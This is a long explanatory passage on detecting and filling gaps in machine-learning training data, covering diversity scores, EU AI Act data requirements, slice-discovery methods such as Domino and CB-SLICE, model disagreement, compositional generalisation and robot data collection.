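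The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, starts from the similarity between every pair of examples. You divide the matrix of similarities by the number of examples, take its eigenvalues λᵢ, and compute exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). The score is 1 if all the examples are identical and equals the number of examples if every pair has zero similarity. When similarity is the cosine between embeddings, the Vendi score measures almost the same thing as the spectrum score, because the eigenvalues match those of the embeddings' covariance matrix except for some extra zeros and the effect of subtracting the mean.

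A low score on either measure suggests that something is missing from the data but doesn't identify what. In the two-feature model, for example, a data set might have x₂ always 0, x₁ always 0, or the two always equal. In each case, all the variation lies along one line, so the covariance matrix has one positive eigenvalue and one that is zero, and the effective number of dimensions is exactly 1. The first data set needs examples in which x₂ varies, the second needs examples in which x₁ varies, and the third needs examples in which they differ. The score is the same because it is calculated from the amounts of variation and doesn't depend on their directions.

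Engineers could inspect the directions, but a direction in a list of 2,048 numbers isn't labelled with a name like "night". And if the network has learned to ignore lighting, no score based on its embedding can reveal that the lighting never varied. Hashemi and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with weather. A general-purpose network gave rainy and clear street scenes very similar embeddings because they contained the same kinds of objects, so they had to switch to a network trained to recognise weather.

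Scoring each labelled factor separately avoids the naming problem. DataEval offers two scores that ecologists use to measure species diversity, both running from 0 (all examples have the same value) to 1 (evenly spread). If 90 percent of the supermarket's photographs show white light and 10 percent yellow, the Simpson score is 0.22 and the Shannon score is 0.47. Simpson is lower because it gives more weight to the dominant value, so a fixed pass mark means little unless the score is specified. Both scores also depend on the list of values. If the list contains only white and yellow, an even split scores 1 even though the data has no photographs in dim light. It therefore helps to take the values from the operational design domain rather than from the data.

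### The legal duty to look for gaps

European Union law will soon require some developers to find and address gaps in their data. Article 10 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems trained with data, such as tools for judging whether an offender will reoffend. Paragraph 2(h) requires providers to identify relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with the Act, and to work out how to address them. The duty applies to validation and test data as well as training data, so a test set without night images can also be a legal problem.

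Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act requires data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Paragraph 4 adds that the data must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as its intended purpose requires. This is close to asking for an operational design domain, though the article doesn't use the term. The article also doesn't specify a value of t, a minimum number of examples or a diversity score, so a provider has to choose a measure and be able to defend it.

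These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. According to the law firm VdA, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are built into products or serve as their safety components.

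## How can dimensions that nobody listed be found?

Counting examples finds gaps only in factors that somebody has listed, which is why it missed many of the failures on Cody and colleagues' rotated digits. To find unlisted factors, engineers can examine a model's errors, compare models that fit the training data equally well, or use knowledge from outside the data set.

### Grouping a model's errors

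Some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that these models often make mistakes on patients without a drain, many of whom have yet to receive treatment. The X-rays had labels for the disease but may have had none for the drain.

Slice discovery is an automatic search for groups like this one. You pass a labelled validation set through a network and record each image's embedding. An algorithm then finds groups of similar images on which the model makes many errors. A person or a language model looks for a property that the images in a group share, such as "no chest drain". You then collect new images with that property and check whether the model does worse on them.

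Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced an early system called GEORGE, which clusters the images of each class using the embeddings of the model under test. They point out that this should work because a model's answer depends only on its embedding. If the model's accuracy differs between patients with and without drains, the two groups' embeddings must be distributed differently, though the difference may be too small for a clustering algorithm to detect. Standard algorithms often missed small clusters, which frequently contained the rare, error-prone subclasses, so GEORGE splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and discards the spurious ones.

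GEORGE then trains a new model to minimise the loss on whichever cluster currently has the highest average loss. On four image tasks, this reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by an average of 22 percent. The same training with the true subclass labels reduced it by 51 percent, so the clusters provided less than half the benefit of the true labels.

Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, a vision-language model, or from similar models for medical data. It assumes that each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. For an image with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ, the fit to slice j is

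P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ.

The number γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the image's appearance. At γ = 0, Domino clusters images by appearance alone, while a large γ makes it group them mostly by type of error. To name a slice, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class from the average embedding of the slice. It then searches a list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the difference.

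Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew the underperforming slice, and it found the slice in 36 percent of them. On natural images, it ranked the correct name first for 35 percent of rare slices and 41 percent of slices caused by a spurious feature. CLIP's embeddings worked much better than those of the tested models, except when the errors came from a spurious feature. This exception makes sense because a model that relies on a feature has to represent it. The researchers warn that such tools could give engineers a false sense of security, which is a risk with Domino because it missed almost two-thirds of the known slices.

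### How many discovered slices are real?

Errors also cluster by chance. Suppose a model is 90 percent accurate on every kind of image, and you divide 10,000 validation images into 500 groups of 20. About six groups will contain at least six errors, an accuracy of 70 percent or lower, and somebody will probably think of a property that the images in each of those groups share. If you then collect 40 new images with that property, the chance that accuracy will again be 70 percent or lower is less than one in 2,000.

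Slice discovery makes the problem worse because it selects images partly for being errors. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model that is 90 percent accurate on photographs of zebras with people. A method could return only the misclassified 10 percent, and an engineer would wrongly conclude that the model always fails on such photographs. The description "zebras with people" fits every returned image but doesn't explain the errors.

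Plumb and colleagues measured false discoveries using models whose weaknesses they knew completely. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes, deliberately mislabelled certain kinds, and trained networks to detect squares. On these pictures, four slice discovery methods found 43 to 88 percent of the planted weaknesses, and 2 to 9 percent of the slices they reported were false. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the same methods found only 9 to 48 percent, even though the researchers had relaxed the criteria for a match. They could not calculate a false discovery rate for COCO because nobody knows all the weaknesses of a model trained on real photographs.

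The methods also did worse when a model had several weaknesses, often because they merged two into one slice. This matters because real models probably have many. Plumb and colleagues cite earlier research in which fixing one weakness often made others worse.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can draw correct conclusions from slices, which are groups of similar examples. They showed 15 computer science students slices of COCO images and asked them to describe where the model failed. For each description, the researchers looked for up to 40 new images that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object class overall.

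Only 51 percent of the 136 descriptions that could be checked were correct. The figure was 73 percent for slices from Domino, 49 percent for slices from a method called PlaneSpot, and 35 percent for randomly chosen errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. With Domino and PlaneSpot, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all descriptions, so how well a description fits a slice doesn't indicate whether it is correct. When three students saw the same slice, all three gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

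An engineer who skips the test on fresh images may therefore pay for data the model doesn't need. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also retrieve counterexamples, which are images that fit the description but the model gets right.

### Newer ways to find and name slices

A slice's name is more useful if it refers to something the model's answer depends on. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gets such names by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

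For each misclassified image, CB-SLICE sets each concept to present and then to absent, and measures how much the class probabilities change. It keeps the most influential concepts, clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts, and names each cluster after the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

The usual measure of success is Precision@10. For each true slice, you take the ten images most strongly assigned to each discovered slice, calculate the share that belongs to the true slice, and keep the highest share. The table gives the averages for one way of training the concept model.

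| Data set | True slices | GEORGE | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water birds on land, land birds on water | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of 1s not coloured red, pairs of 2s | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

These scores overstate how well CB-SLICE would find a dimension that nobody had listed. The concepts for Waterbirds included the background, and those for MNIST-Sum included "red", so the method only had to pick the right item from a list. CB-SLICE also found some failures that the researchers hadn't planned. For example, it traced one group of errors on land birds to the concept "medium size". About 94 percent of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so size acted as a spurious feature alongside the background.

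CB-SLICE can also help show what kind of data is missing. If the model gets the important concepts right but the class wrong, it has probably seen too few examples of that combination of concepts. One such slice contained blond men without big noses, who made up about 1.5 percent of their group in CelebA, compared with about 22 percent for blond women without big noses. If the model gets a concept wrong, it may need more varied examples of that concept.

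*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with possible explanations instead of clusters. The system, developed at Apple, looks for weaknesses in object detectors, which locate each object in a picture. A language model writes hypotheses such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a vision-language model scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the hypothesis. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises, so the system discards hypotheses without this trend. It kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" but rejected a hypothesis about very distant cars because their errors showed no consistent trend.

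To test the system, the researchers ran several models on about 12,000 images. Three experts defined 42 slices from the errors, half for detection and half for segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel), and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competitor, HiBug2, which searches combinations of descriptive tags. Of GH-ESD's 102 candidate slices, 74 percent were relevant to a true slice, compared with 36 percent of HiBug2's 3,666. However, the same language model judged relevance and wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses.

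The trend test may also produce more false discoveries in practice than it did on this benchmark. The system measures the trend in many small ranges of scores and keeps the steepest, and with enough ranges one will probably rise by chance. The benchmark hides much of this problem because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank-correlation test with a correction for testing many hypotheses, and it worked about as well. The corrected test seems safer for a model with ordinary, scattered errors.

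Using a slice to improve a model gives better evidence that the slice is real. When the researchers trained a detector further on COCO's bicycle images, its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 28.6. When they gave extra weight to images of bicycles partly hidden by people, without adding new photographs, it rose to 33.6.

These methods can find only failures that are already in the validation set. If every collapsed lung in that set belongs to a patient with a drain, there are no errors on untreated patients to group. Results for Domino on Waterbirds suggest how much this can matter. Zhang and colleagues list its Precision@10 as 1.00, while Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.72. The official validation set breaks the link between bird and background, but Konforti and colleagues replaced it with a sample of the training data, where water birds on land are rare.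 The models and settings may also have differed, so the change of validation set is unlikely to explain the whole gap. An engineer who sets aside part of the training data for validation faces the same difficulty as Konforti and colleagues, because combinations that are rare in training will also be rare in validation.

### Inputs on which models disagree

Two models that fit the training data equally well can give different answers to a new input. Such a disagreement shows that the training data wasn't enough to determine the answer, and you can detect it without a label for the input.

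In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called the problem of recognising such cases "inductive ambiguity identification". They illustrated it with a parable about a network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to measure brightness. They wanted a classifier that would notice that the training data had no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask a person for help. Dietterich told them that a classifier in his laboratory had identified insects on microscope slides by the size of the air bubbles, because his team had prepared the slides for different insects on different days.

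In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year, Taylor suggested that these ambiguities could guide data collection as well as prompt requests for help with particular inputs. Engineers could supply training data "tailored to the dimensions along which the original data was uninformative".

For example, suppose that every lemon in the supermarket's photographs came in netting and no other fruit did. The rules "it's a lemon if it has pointed ends" and "it's a lemon if it's in netting" would then both fit all the photographs. So would a rule that requires both properties and a rule that accepts either one.

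| Rule for "lemon" | Netted lemon | Loose tomato | Loose lemon | Netted tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ends | yes | no | yes | no |
| Netting | yes | no | no | yes |
| Both | yes | no | no | no |
| Either | yes | no | yes | yes |

The training data contains only the first two kinds of fruit, on which all four rules agree. Labelling one loose lemon eliminates "netting" and "both". Labelling one netted tomato then eliminates "either" and leaves the correct rule. The disagreements show which two photographs to take, even if nobody suspected the netting beforehand.

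KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning turns this into a general procedure. The learner keeps every rule that is consistent with the data so far, answers only when they all give the same answer, and otherwise asks a person for the label. If it starts with N rules that give definite answers, one of which is correct, it needs at most N − 1 labels, because each label eliminates at least one rule. In 2016, efficient versions existed only for small sets of rules and for linear rules with few inputs.

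The guarantee also requires the correct rule to be in the set. If fruit looks different under yellow light and none of the four rules accounts for that, they could all give the same wrong answer.

Engineers can't list every rule that a neural network could learn, so they might train several copies from different random starting weights and compare their answers. But the copies may be too similar. In the earlier linear example where x₂ always equals x₁, training changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. If the starting weights are random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the copies' predictions for the input (1, 0) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The correct answer is 1, so all the copies are wrong by nearly the same amount.

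To make the copies disagree more, you could train each new model to fit the labels while differing as much as possible from the earlier ones on a pool of unlabelled images. The pool still has to include a loose lemon or something like it, although Taylor and colleagues note that the learner could also generate an image to be labelled. If none of the networks can represent a feature, their disagreement can't reveal it.

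Disagreement between models also produces false discoveries. Models may disagree about a photograph because it is so blurred that people would disagree too. To check, you can label some of the disputed inputs, add them to the training data and retrain. If the models then agree on other inputs of the same kind, the data probably had a gap. If people can't label the inputs consistently, collecting more of them won't help.

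### Knowledge from outside the data set

Language models can suggest useful hypotheses about what makes photographs hard to interpret. In tests of GH-ESD, hypotheses generated from a short description of the task reached a Precision@10 of 0.62. Hypotheses based on captions of the actual images reached only 0.21, but using both kinds raised the score to 0.73. The benchmark consists mostly of street scenes and everyday objects, which people have written a great deal about, so a language model would probably suggest fewer useful factors for, say, X-rays of turbine blades.

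A language model's suggestions can replace a labelled test set. *Vision Model Diagnosis and Improvement Via Large Pretrained Models* (Wang, 2024) uses a generative model to find changes to an image that expose a classifier's weaknesses, then identifies those changes using a list of attributes proposed by GPT-4. This can reveal failures that no existing photograph would show. But it can find only changes that the generator can produce, and name only those on the list.

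People can also search for failures directly. Researchers call a mistake that a model makes with high confidence an "unknown unknown", because the model's output gives no sign of the error. Chen (2024), in *Blind Spot Illumination in LLMs through Data Valuation and Synthetic Sample Generation*, describes an influential 2015 project called Beat the Machine, which paid people to write inputs that a model would get wrong, and paid more for larger errors. The project also needed trusted people to check the answers, since the model couldn't. In a later version, people saw simple rules that described when a model was confident, and tried to alter an example so that it broke one of the rules.

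Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, compared people with GPT-3.5 Turbo at a similar task. They started with confident mistakes by two smaller language models, and had provoked many of these mistakes by altering words or letters. For example, a classifier judged a sentence positive after "dejected" replaced "sad". The participant first explained the mistake, in this example as a problem with less common words, then guessed at a different weakness that nobody had yet observed, and wrote new training examples for both.

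These examples added only 2 percent to the training data. After retraining on them, the smaller models made 22 percent fewer confident mistakes with GPT-3.5's examples and 16 percent fewer with people's, while accuracy stayed about the same. People did better on some tasks that were more familiar to them, but they cost over ten times as much as GPT-3.5.

The results are weaker evidence of filled gaps than they seem. The study counted a mistake as confident if the model gave its answer a probability of at least 0.65, but each task had only two possible answers, so a model that is purely guessing would give its answer 0.5. A model that made the same mistakes with a probability of 0.6 would count as improved. The researchers acknowledge that, in their main experiments, a fall in confident mistakes is only indirect evidence that they fixed a blind spot.

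Nobody can propose a factor that doesn't exist yet. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets learning about the tank classifier and disguising their tanks as American ones. To catch changes like this, engineers need to compare the inputs a system receives in use with its training data.

One automatic way to do this is to adapt Domino's naming step. You subtract the average embedding of the training images from that of the images in use, then search for the phrase that best matches the difference. For the supermarket's second branch, the phrase might be "under yellow light". This requires no labels, but averages can hide missing combinations. Suppose the training photographs show loose fruit under white lamps and bagged fruit under yellow ones, in equal numbers, while the second branch has the opposite pairing. In both sets, half the images show bags and half show yellow light. If the embedding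 represents light and packaging separately, the two averages are identical, even though every image from the second branch shows a combination missing from the training data.

A classifier trained to tell the two sets of images apart could find this difference if it can use light and packaging together. Someone would then have to work out which property it was using. Many of the differences it found would be harmless, so engineers would still need to label a sample of the unusual images and check whether the till makes more mistakes on them.

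## Must every combination of conditions be covered?

A combination missing from the training data does no harm if the model handles it correctly anyway. The amount of data needed to fill gaps therefore depends on compositional generalisation, a model's ability to handle new combinations of values it has seen separately. The self-navigating ship has six factors of four values each. Engineers may need images of all 4,096 combinations if its model can't combine familiar values, but only 19 in the best case.

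### When 19 examples are enough

The best case is one in which the correct answer is a number and each factor adds its own contribution to it:

y = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₆(x₆).

The first example sets every factor to a baseline value, such as a clear day in open water, and its answer is y₀. A second example changes only the light, from day to dusk. Subtracting y₀ from the new answer cancels the five unchanged contributions and leaves what dusk adds compared with day. Each factor has three values besides its baseline, so 1 + 6 × 3 = 19 examples are enough to find all the differences. The predicted answer for any other combination is y₀ plus the difference for each factor that has changed.

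With k factors that each have n possible values, the method needs 1 + k(n − 1) examples, while covering every combination takes nᵏ. If each factor has four values, going from six factors to seven raises the number of examples from 19 to 22 for the method and from 4,096 to 16,384 for full coverage.

The same 19 examples can be badly misleading if two factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A camera may cope with a wet road at noon and with a low sun on a dry road, but a low sun on a wet road can fill the picture with glare. To see the problem in numbers, label each factor's values 0, 1, 2 and 3, with 0 as the baseline, and compare two rules:

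y = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆

y = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆ + x₁x₂.

In all 19 examples, x₁ or x₂ is 0, so the extra term vanishes and both rules give the same answers. When x₁ and x₂ are both 3 and the rest are 0, the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 15. If the second rule is true, a model that learned the first fits its training data perfectly but is wrong by 9 on this input.

If the engineers know which two factors interact, nine more examples are enough, one for each pairing of those factors' values above 0. If any pair might interact, they need nine examples for each of the 15 pairs. Interactions among three or more factors require even more examples.

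| Most factors that can interact at once | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no interactions) | 19 |
| 2 | 154 |
| 3 | 694 |
| 6 | 4,096 |

Each of these numbers is a minimum because it equals the number of independent quantities in the rule. A few dozen images can't determine 154 unknowns, even though they can include every pair of values.

### What the model must share with the data

Interactions matter less if the model already combines the factors in the right way. Suppose a model learns prices from three examples: one kilo of bananas costs €2, three kilos of bananas cost €6 and one kilo of lemons costs €3. If it multiplies price per kilo by weight, it correctly predicts €9 for three kilos of lemons, whereas if it starts from €2 and adds €1 for the change of fruit and €4 for the extra weight, it predicts €7.

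Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, turn this idea into a theorem. They describe data as the output of separate component functions, φ₁ to φ_K, whose results a composition function C then combines:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

In the price example, C is multiplication. The theorem gives conditions under which a model that fits the training data perfectly is also right on every new combination. The model must use the same C as the data, though it can learn the component functions. The training data must include every value of every component, in enough different combinations to reveal each component's full contribution. (There are also some technical conditions, such as smoothness.)

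They tested this on pictures of two simple shapes, one of which could partly hide the other. Each shape had its own position, size, colour and form, and a network had to draw the picture from a list of these properties. One network was monolithic, with no built-in division into shapes. The second drew each shape separately and then laid one over the other. The table shows how well each network drew pictures from the full range of combinations, measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

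| Training pictures | Monolithic network | Network that draws shapes separately |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all combinations | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| Only one shape varies at a time | −0.500 | 0.951 |

The monolithic network could learn the task, since it did well after training on a random sample. After training on pictures in which only one shape varied at a time, it still scored 0.948 on new pictures of the same kind, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the failure.

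Performance fell, as expected, when the conditions were broken. When the training data left out a range of positions for one shape, the second network's R² fell to 0.895, with the errors concentrated in that range. When the two shapes were always in nearly the same place, the front one always hid parts of the other, and R² fell to 0.589. But another version of the network scored 0.979 even though it could not meet the condition about revealing each component, so the conditions are sufficient but not all necessary. The hardest condition to meet in practice is knowing C. Laying one object over another is a fair approximation for photographs, but nobody can write down the equivalent for language.

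A recognition model works in the other direction, from pictures to properties. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) derives the structure its embeddings need for a linear classifier to read each property reliably. Reliably here means that a classifier trained on any permitted subset of combinations is right on all the rest, and that its probabilities don't depend on which subset was used. One permitted kind of subset is a baseline combination plus, for each property, one example in which only that property changes. For properties with two values, the paper proves that the embedding must be a sum of one vector per property, and that changes in different properties must move it at right angles to each other. It also proves that embeddings with this structure are sufficient to meet both requirements.

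The researchers call the strict requirement of identical probabilities an idealisation, and real networks fall well short of it. In pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINO, sums of one vector per value explained roughly 40 to 60 percent of the relevant variation in the embeddings, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. Networks with higher percentages also did better on unseen combinations, although this correlation doesn't prove that the additive structure was the reason.

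### More combinations or more images?

With a fixed number of training images, engineers can include many images of a few combinations or fewer images of each of many combinations. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this choice on several data sets in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. One data set had photographs of six types of toy vehicle from six angles, and another had realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models seen from five ranges of angle. In each data set, they held out one combination per vehicle, each with a different angle. They trained networks to name both the vehicle and the angle, varying the number of combinations while keeping the number of training images at 70,000 for the toys and 3,400 for the street scenes.

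Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially as the training images covered more of the grid, while accuracy on familiar combinations fell somewhat. The gain may have come from a fuller grid containing angles closer to the held-out ones. To rule this out, the researchers started with the closest angles and added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy still rose.

Network design also mattered. On unseen combinations, two separate networks, one for the vehicle and one for the angle, did much better than a single network with two outputs. On familiar combinations, the single network was as good or slightly better. The separate networks did better on unseen combinations even with an eighth as many neurons, so size doesn't explain the difference. Madan and colleagues attribute it to specialised neurons, such as ones that respond to a particular car from any angle.

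Later experiments suggest that networks may need to see most of the combinations in training. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) describes training ResNet-50 to recognise two properties at once. When each property had three values and training included six of the nine combinations, accuracy on coloured digits fell by about 78 percent on the other three. On most of the data sets, accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90 percent only when training included at least three-quarters of the combinations. The paper also proves that two combinations per value would be enough if the embeddings were sums of independent vectors, so the networks were far from this ideal.

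The same paper reports that accuracy was still 60 to 80 percent lower on unseen combinations even with four times as many images. This is weaker evidence against relying on more data than it seems, because each colour in that test appeared with only one digit. Colour and digit were therefore as inseparable as x₁ and x₂ in the linear model where they were always equal.

Two choices in the 2025 experiments bias the results in opposite directions. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the unseen combinations. An engineer couldn't do this, so the results are optimistic in that respect. But the researchers also used one shared network with two outputs, expecting the sharing to help, and this design did worse on unseen combinations in Madan and colleagues' tests.

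Image generators show a similar pattern. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which many image generators use, to draw simple shapes with requested properties. When the total number of images was fixed, covering more combinations of colour and shape improved accuracy on unseen ones. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve it. The share of combinations needed varied widely between pairs of properties, as the following accuracies on unseen combinations show.

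| Pair of properties | Property scored | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

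Some of these averages come from training runs with very different results, especially the 38.2 percent for count. In the last row, most of the generated pictures contained shapes that touched and merged into one.

Covering three-quarters of the ship's 4,096 combinations would still take 3,072, but the number of different partners each value appears with may matter more than the percentage covered. In another test, Sethi and colleagues varied the number of shapes and colours while keeping about 15,000 training images. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near 40 percent when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59 and 100 percent with four colours, and 100 percent with six or more. If the number of partners is what matters, a factor with many values needs a smaller share of its combinations. None of the researchers tested whether this holds for six factors at once.

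### When a new combination contains a new value

A combination that seems to be only a new pairing of familiar properties can still contain something the model has never seen. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) found an example with object-centric models, which divide a picture into objects and represent each one separately. They trained models to compress and redraw pictures, leaving some combinations of properties out of the training data.

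When the training data left out half the colours of a pill-shaped object, the object-centric model redrew the missing combinations almost perfectly. Its error was 9.8, compared with 180.3 for an ordinary autoencoder, and people could hardly see errors below 20. But when the training data left out half the rotations of a heart, the model seemed to identify the right shape and angle and still drew the heart badly. The researchers attribute this to the small dip at the top of the heart, which looks different at each angle. A list of factors would show "heart" and "90 degrees" as covered, even though the training data contained no dip pointing that way.

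One experiment tested this with the 12 pentominoes, shapes made of five squares. All pentominoes have the same kinds of edges and corners, so a rotation left out of training contains no new local detail. When half the rotations of four shapes were left out, a simplified object-centric model redrew them with an error of 2.2, compared with 10.6 for an ordinary autoencoder.

However, new combinations were easier to redraw than to identify. A classifier trained to identify the shape from the model's embedding was 97.7 percent accurate on familiar combinations and 49.9 percent accurate on new ones. The researchers ran each test with only one set of random starting weights, but that choice is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Good reconstructions are therefore weak evidence of composition in a system that has to recognise objects.

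Models do even worse with values outside the training range. When Sethi and colleagues asked a model for a circle of familiar size in a position beyond any in training, it got the position right 3.7 percent of the time and the size right only 8.9 percent of the time. So a missing value in one factor can also make the model less accurate on another factor that the data covered well.

### Varying one factor at a time

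Composition saves the most money in robotics, where a person usually has to demonstrate each task by hand. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, taught a robot arm to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied five factors, with four values each: the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the height of the table and its surface texture. Demonstrating each of the 1,024 combinations ten times would have required 10,240 demonstrations.

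Their "L" strategy collects data at a baseline and then changes one factor at a time, returning to the baseline after each change. On a grid of two factors, these combinations form the letter L. The strategy needs 16 combinations, which matches the number given by the formula for the additive case, and the researchers recorded ten demonstrations of each. They then tested the robot on all 90 combinations in which two factors differ from the baseline.

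| Demonstrations in the kitchen | Earlier robot data | Successes out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 160 with the L strategy | Yes | 59 |
| 160 with the L strategy | No | 28 |
| 160 of the baseline only | Yes | 22 |

The earlier data came from BridgeData V2, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Neither that collection nor the L strategy was enough alone, but together they let the robot handle about two-thirds of the new pairs. When the fork type and one other factor changed, the robot succeeded in eight of nine tests for each pair, but it succeeded in only two of nine when the fork's position and the table height changed. Position and height both affect how the arm must reach for the fork, so changing both can require a grasp that no demonstration shows. Gao and colleagues suggest covering such physical factors more thoroughly.

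They also tried a "stair" strategy, which changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes. It also uses 16 combinations and would determine an additive rule equally well, but many of its examples differ from the baseline in several factors at once. In two new kitchens, with the earlier data included, the robot succeeded in 31 of 40 trials after stair training, 24 after L training and 1 after training on the baseline only. In simulations with five factors, only the stair clearly beat choosing combinations at random, among their strategies that cover only some of the combinations.

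The L can still be the practical choice when some changes are hard to make. If every new table texture means moving to another kitchen, it is easier to try all the forks in one kitchen than to carry them around. The L also gives each factor equal weight. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* by concentrating on the factors that mattered most.

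### Does composition come from the data or the model?

Madan and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks can handle new combinations if training is varied enough. Uselis and colleagues' 2025 experiments support this conclusion. The additive structure emerged in the embeddings as the network saw more combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues, by contrast, argue in effect that data made of separable parts isn't enough to produce a model that recombines them. Montero and colleagues likewise credit their success to careful data combined with a suitable architecture.

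In Wiedemer and colleagues' experiments, a monolithic network succeeded when it trained on a random sample of all combinations but failed when only one shape varied at a time, while a network with the right structure succeeded both times. When the data covers most combinations, few wrong rules fit it, so the architecture matters less. When the data covers only a baseline and single changes, many rules fit, and the model's structure determines which one it learns. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much coverage an ordinary network needs to succeed without a helpful architecture.

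That structure can come from other training data instead of a designer. With the same 160 demonstrations, the robot's successes rose from 28 to 59 when its training also included earlier robot data. General visual pretraining was much less useful. On a subset of 27 tests, the network trained on BridgeData V2 succeeded 15 times, while of two networks pretrained on other images and videos and then frozen, one succeeded twice and the other never did. Uselis and colleagues also found in 2025 that pretrained vision networks handled new combinations better than networks trained from scratch, but still improved as they saw more combinations in training.

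Engineers can measure how well their own model composes by testing it with two factors changed at once, as Gao and colleagues did. They then need to add data only for the pairs that fail. Covering every combination of fork position and table height, with the other factors at their baseline, would add nine combinations to the robot's original 16. Testing pairs can't reveal a failure that appears only when three factors change together, so the test should also include some larger combinations.

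## What can designed transformations of existing data add?

Once engineers know what their training data lacks, the easiest way to supply it is often to alter the examples they already have. The supermarket could tint its photographs taken under white light yellow instead of photographing the fruit again. Collecting real examples of every condition soon becomes impractical. In *Feature Space Transfer for Data Augmentation*, Liu, Dixit and colleagues (2018) cite an older recommendation to photograph each object from 9 heights and 36 directions under 6 kinds of lighting, which makes 1,944 images per object. They calculate that doing this for ImageNet would produce close to two billion images.

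Ordinary training looks for the model f with the smallest average loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Augmentation replaces each input x with T(x, θ), where T is a transformation such as tinting and θ is its setting, drawn at random from a range the engineers choose. With N examples, training then minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ E_θ[ ℓ( f(T(xᵢ, θ)), yᵢ ) ],

where ℓ is the loss and E_θ is the average over all settings. In practice, the training program doesn't compute that average. It draws a new θ each time it uses a photograph, so the model rarely gets exactly the same picture twice.

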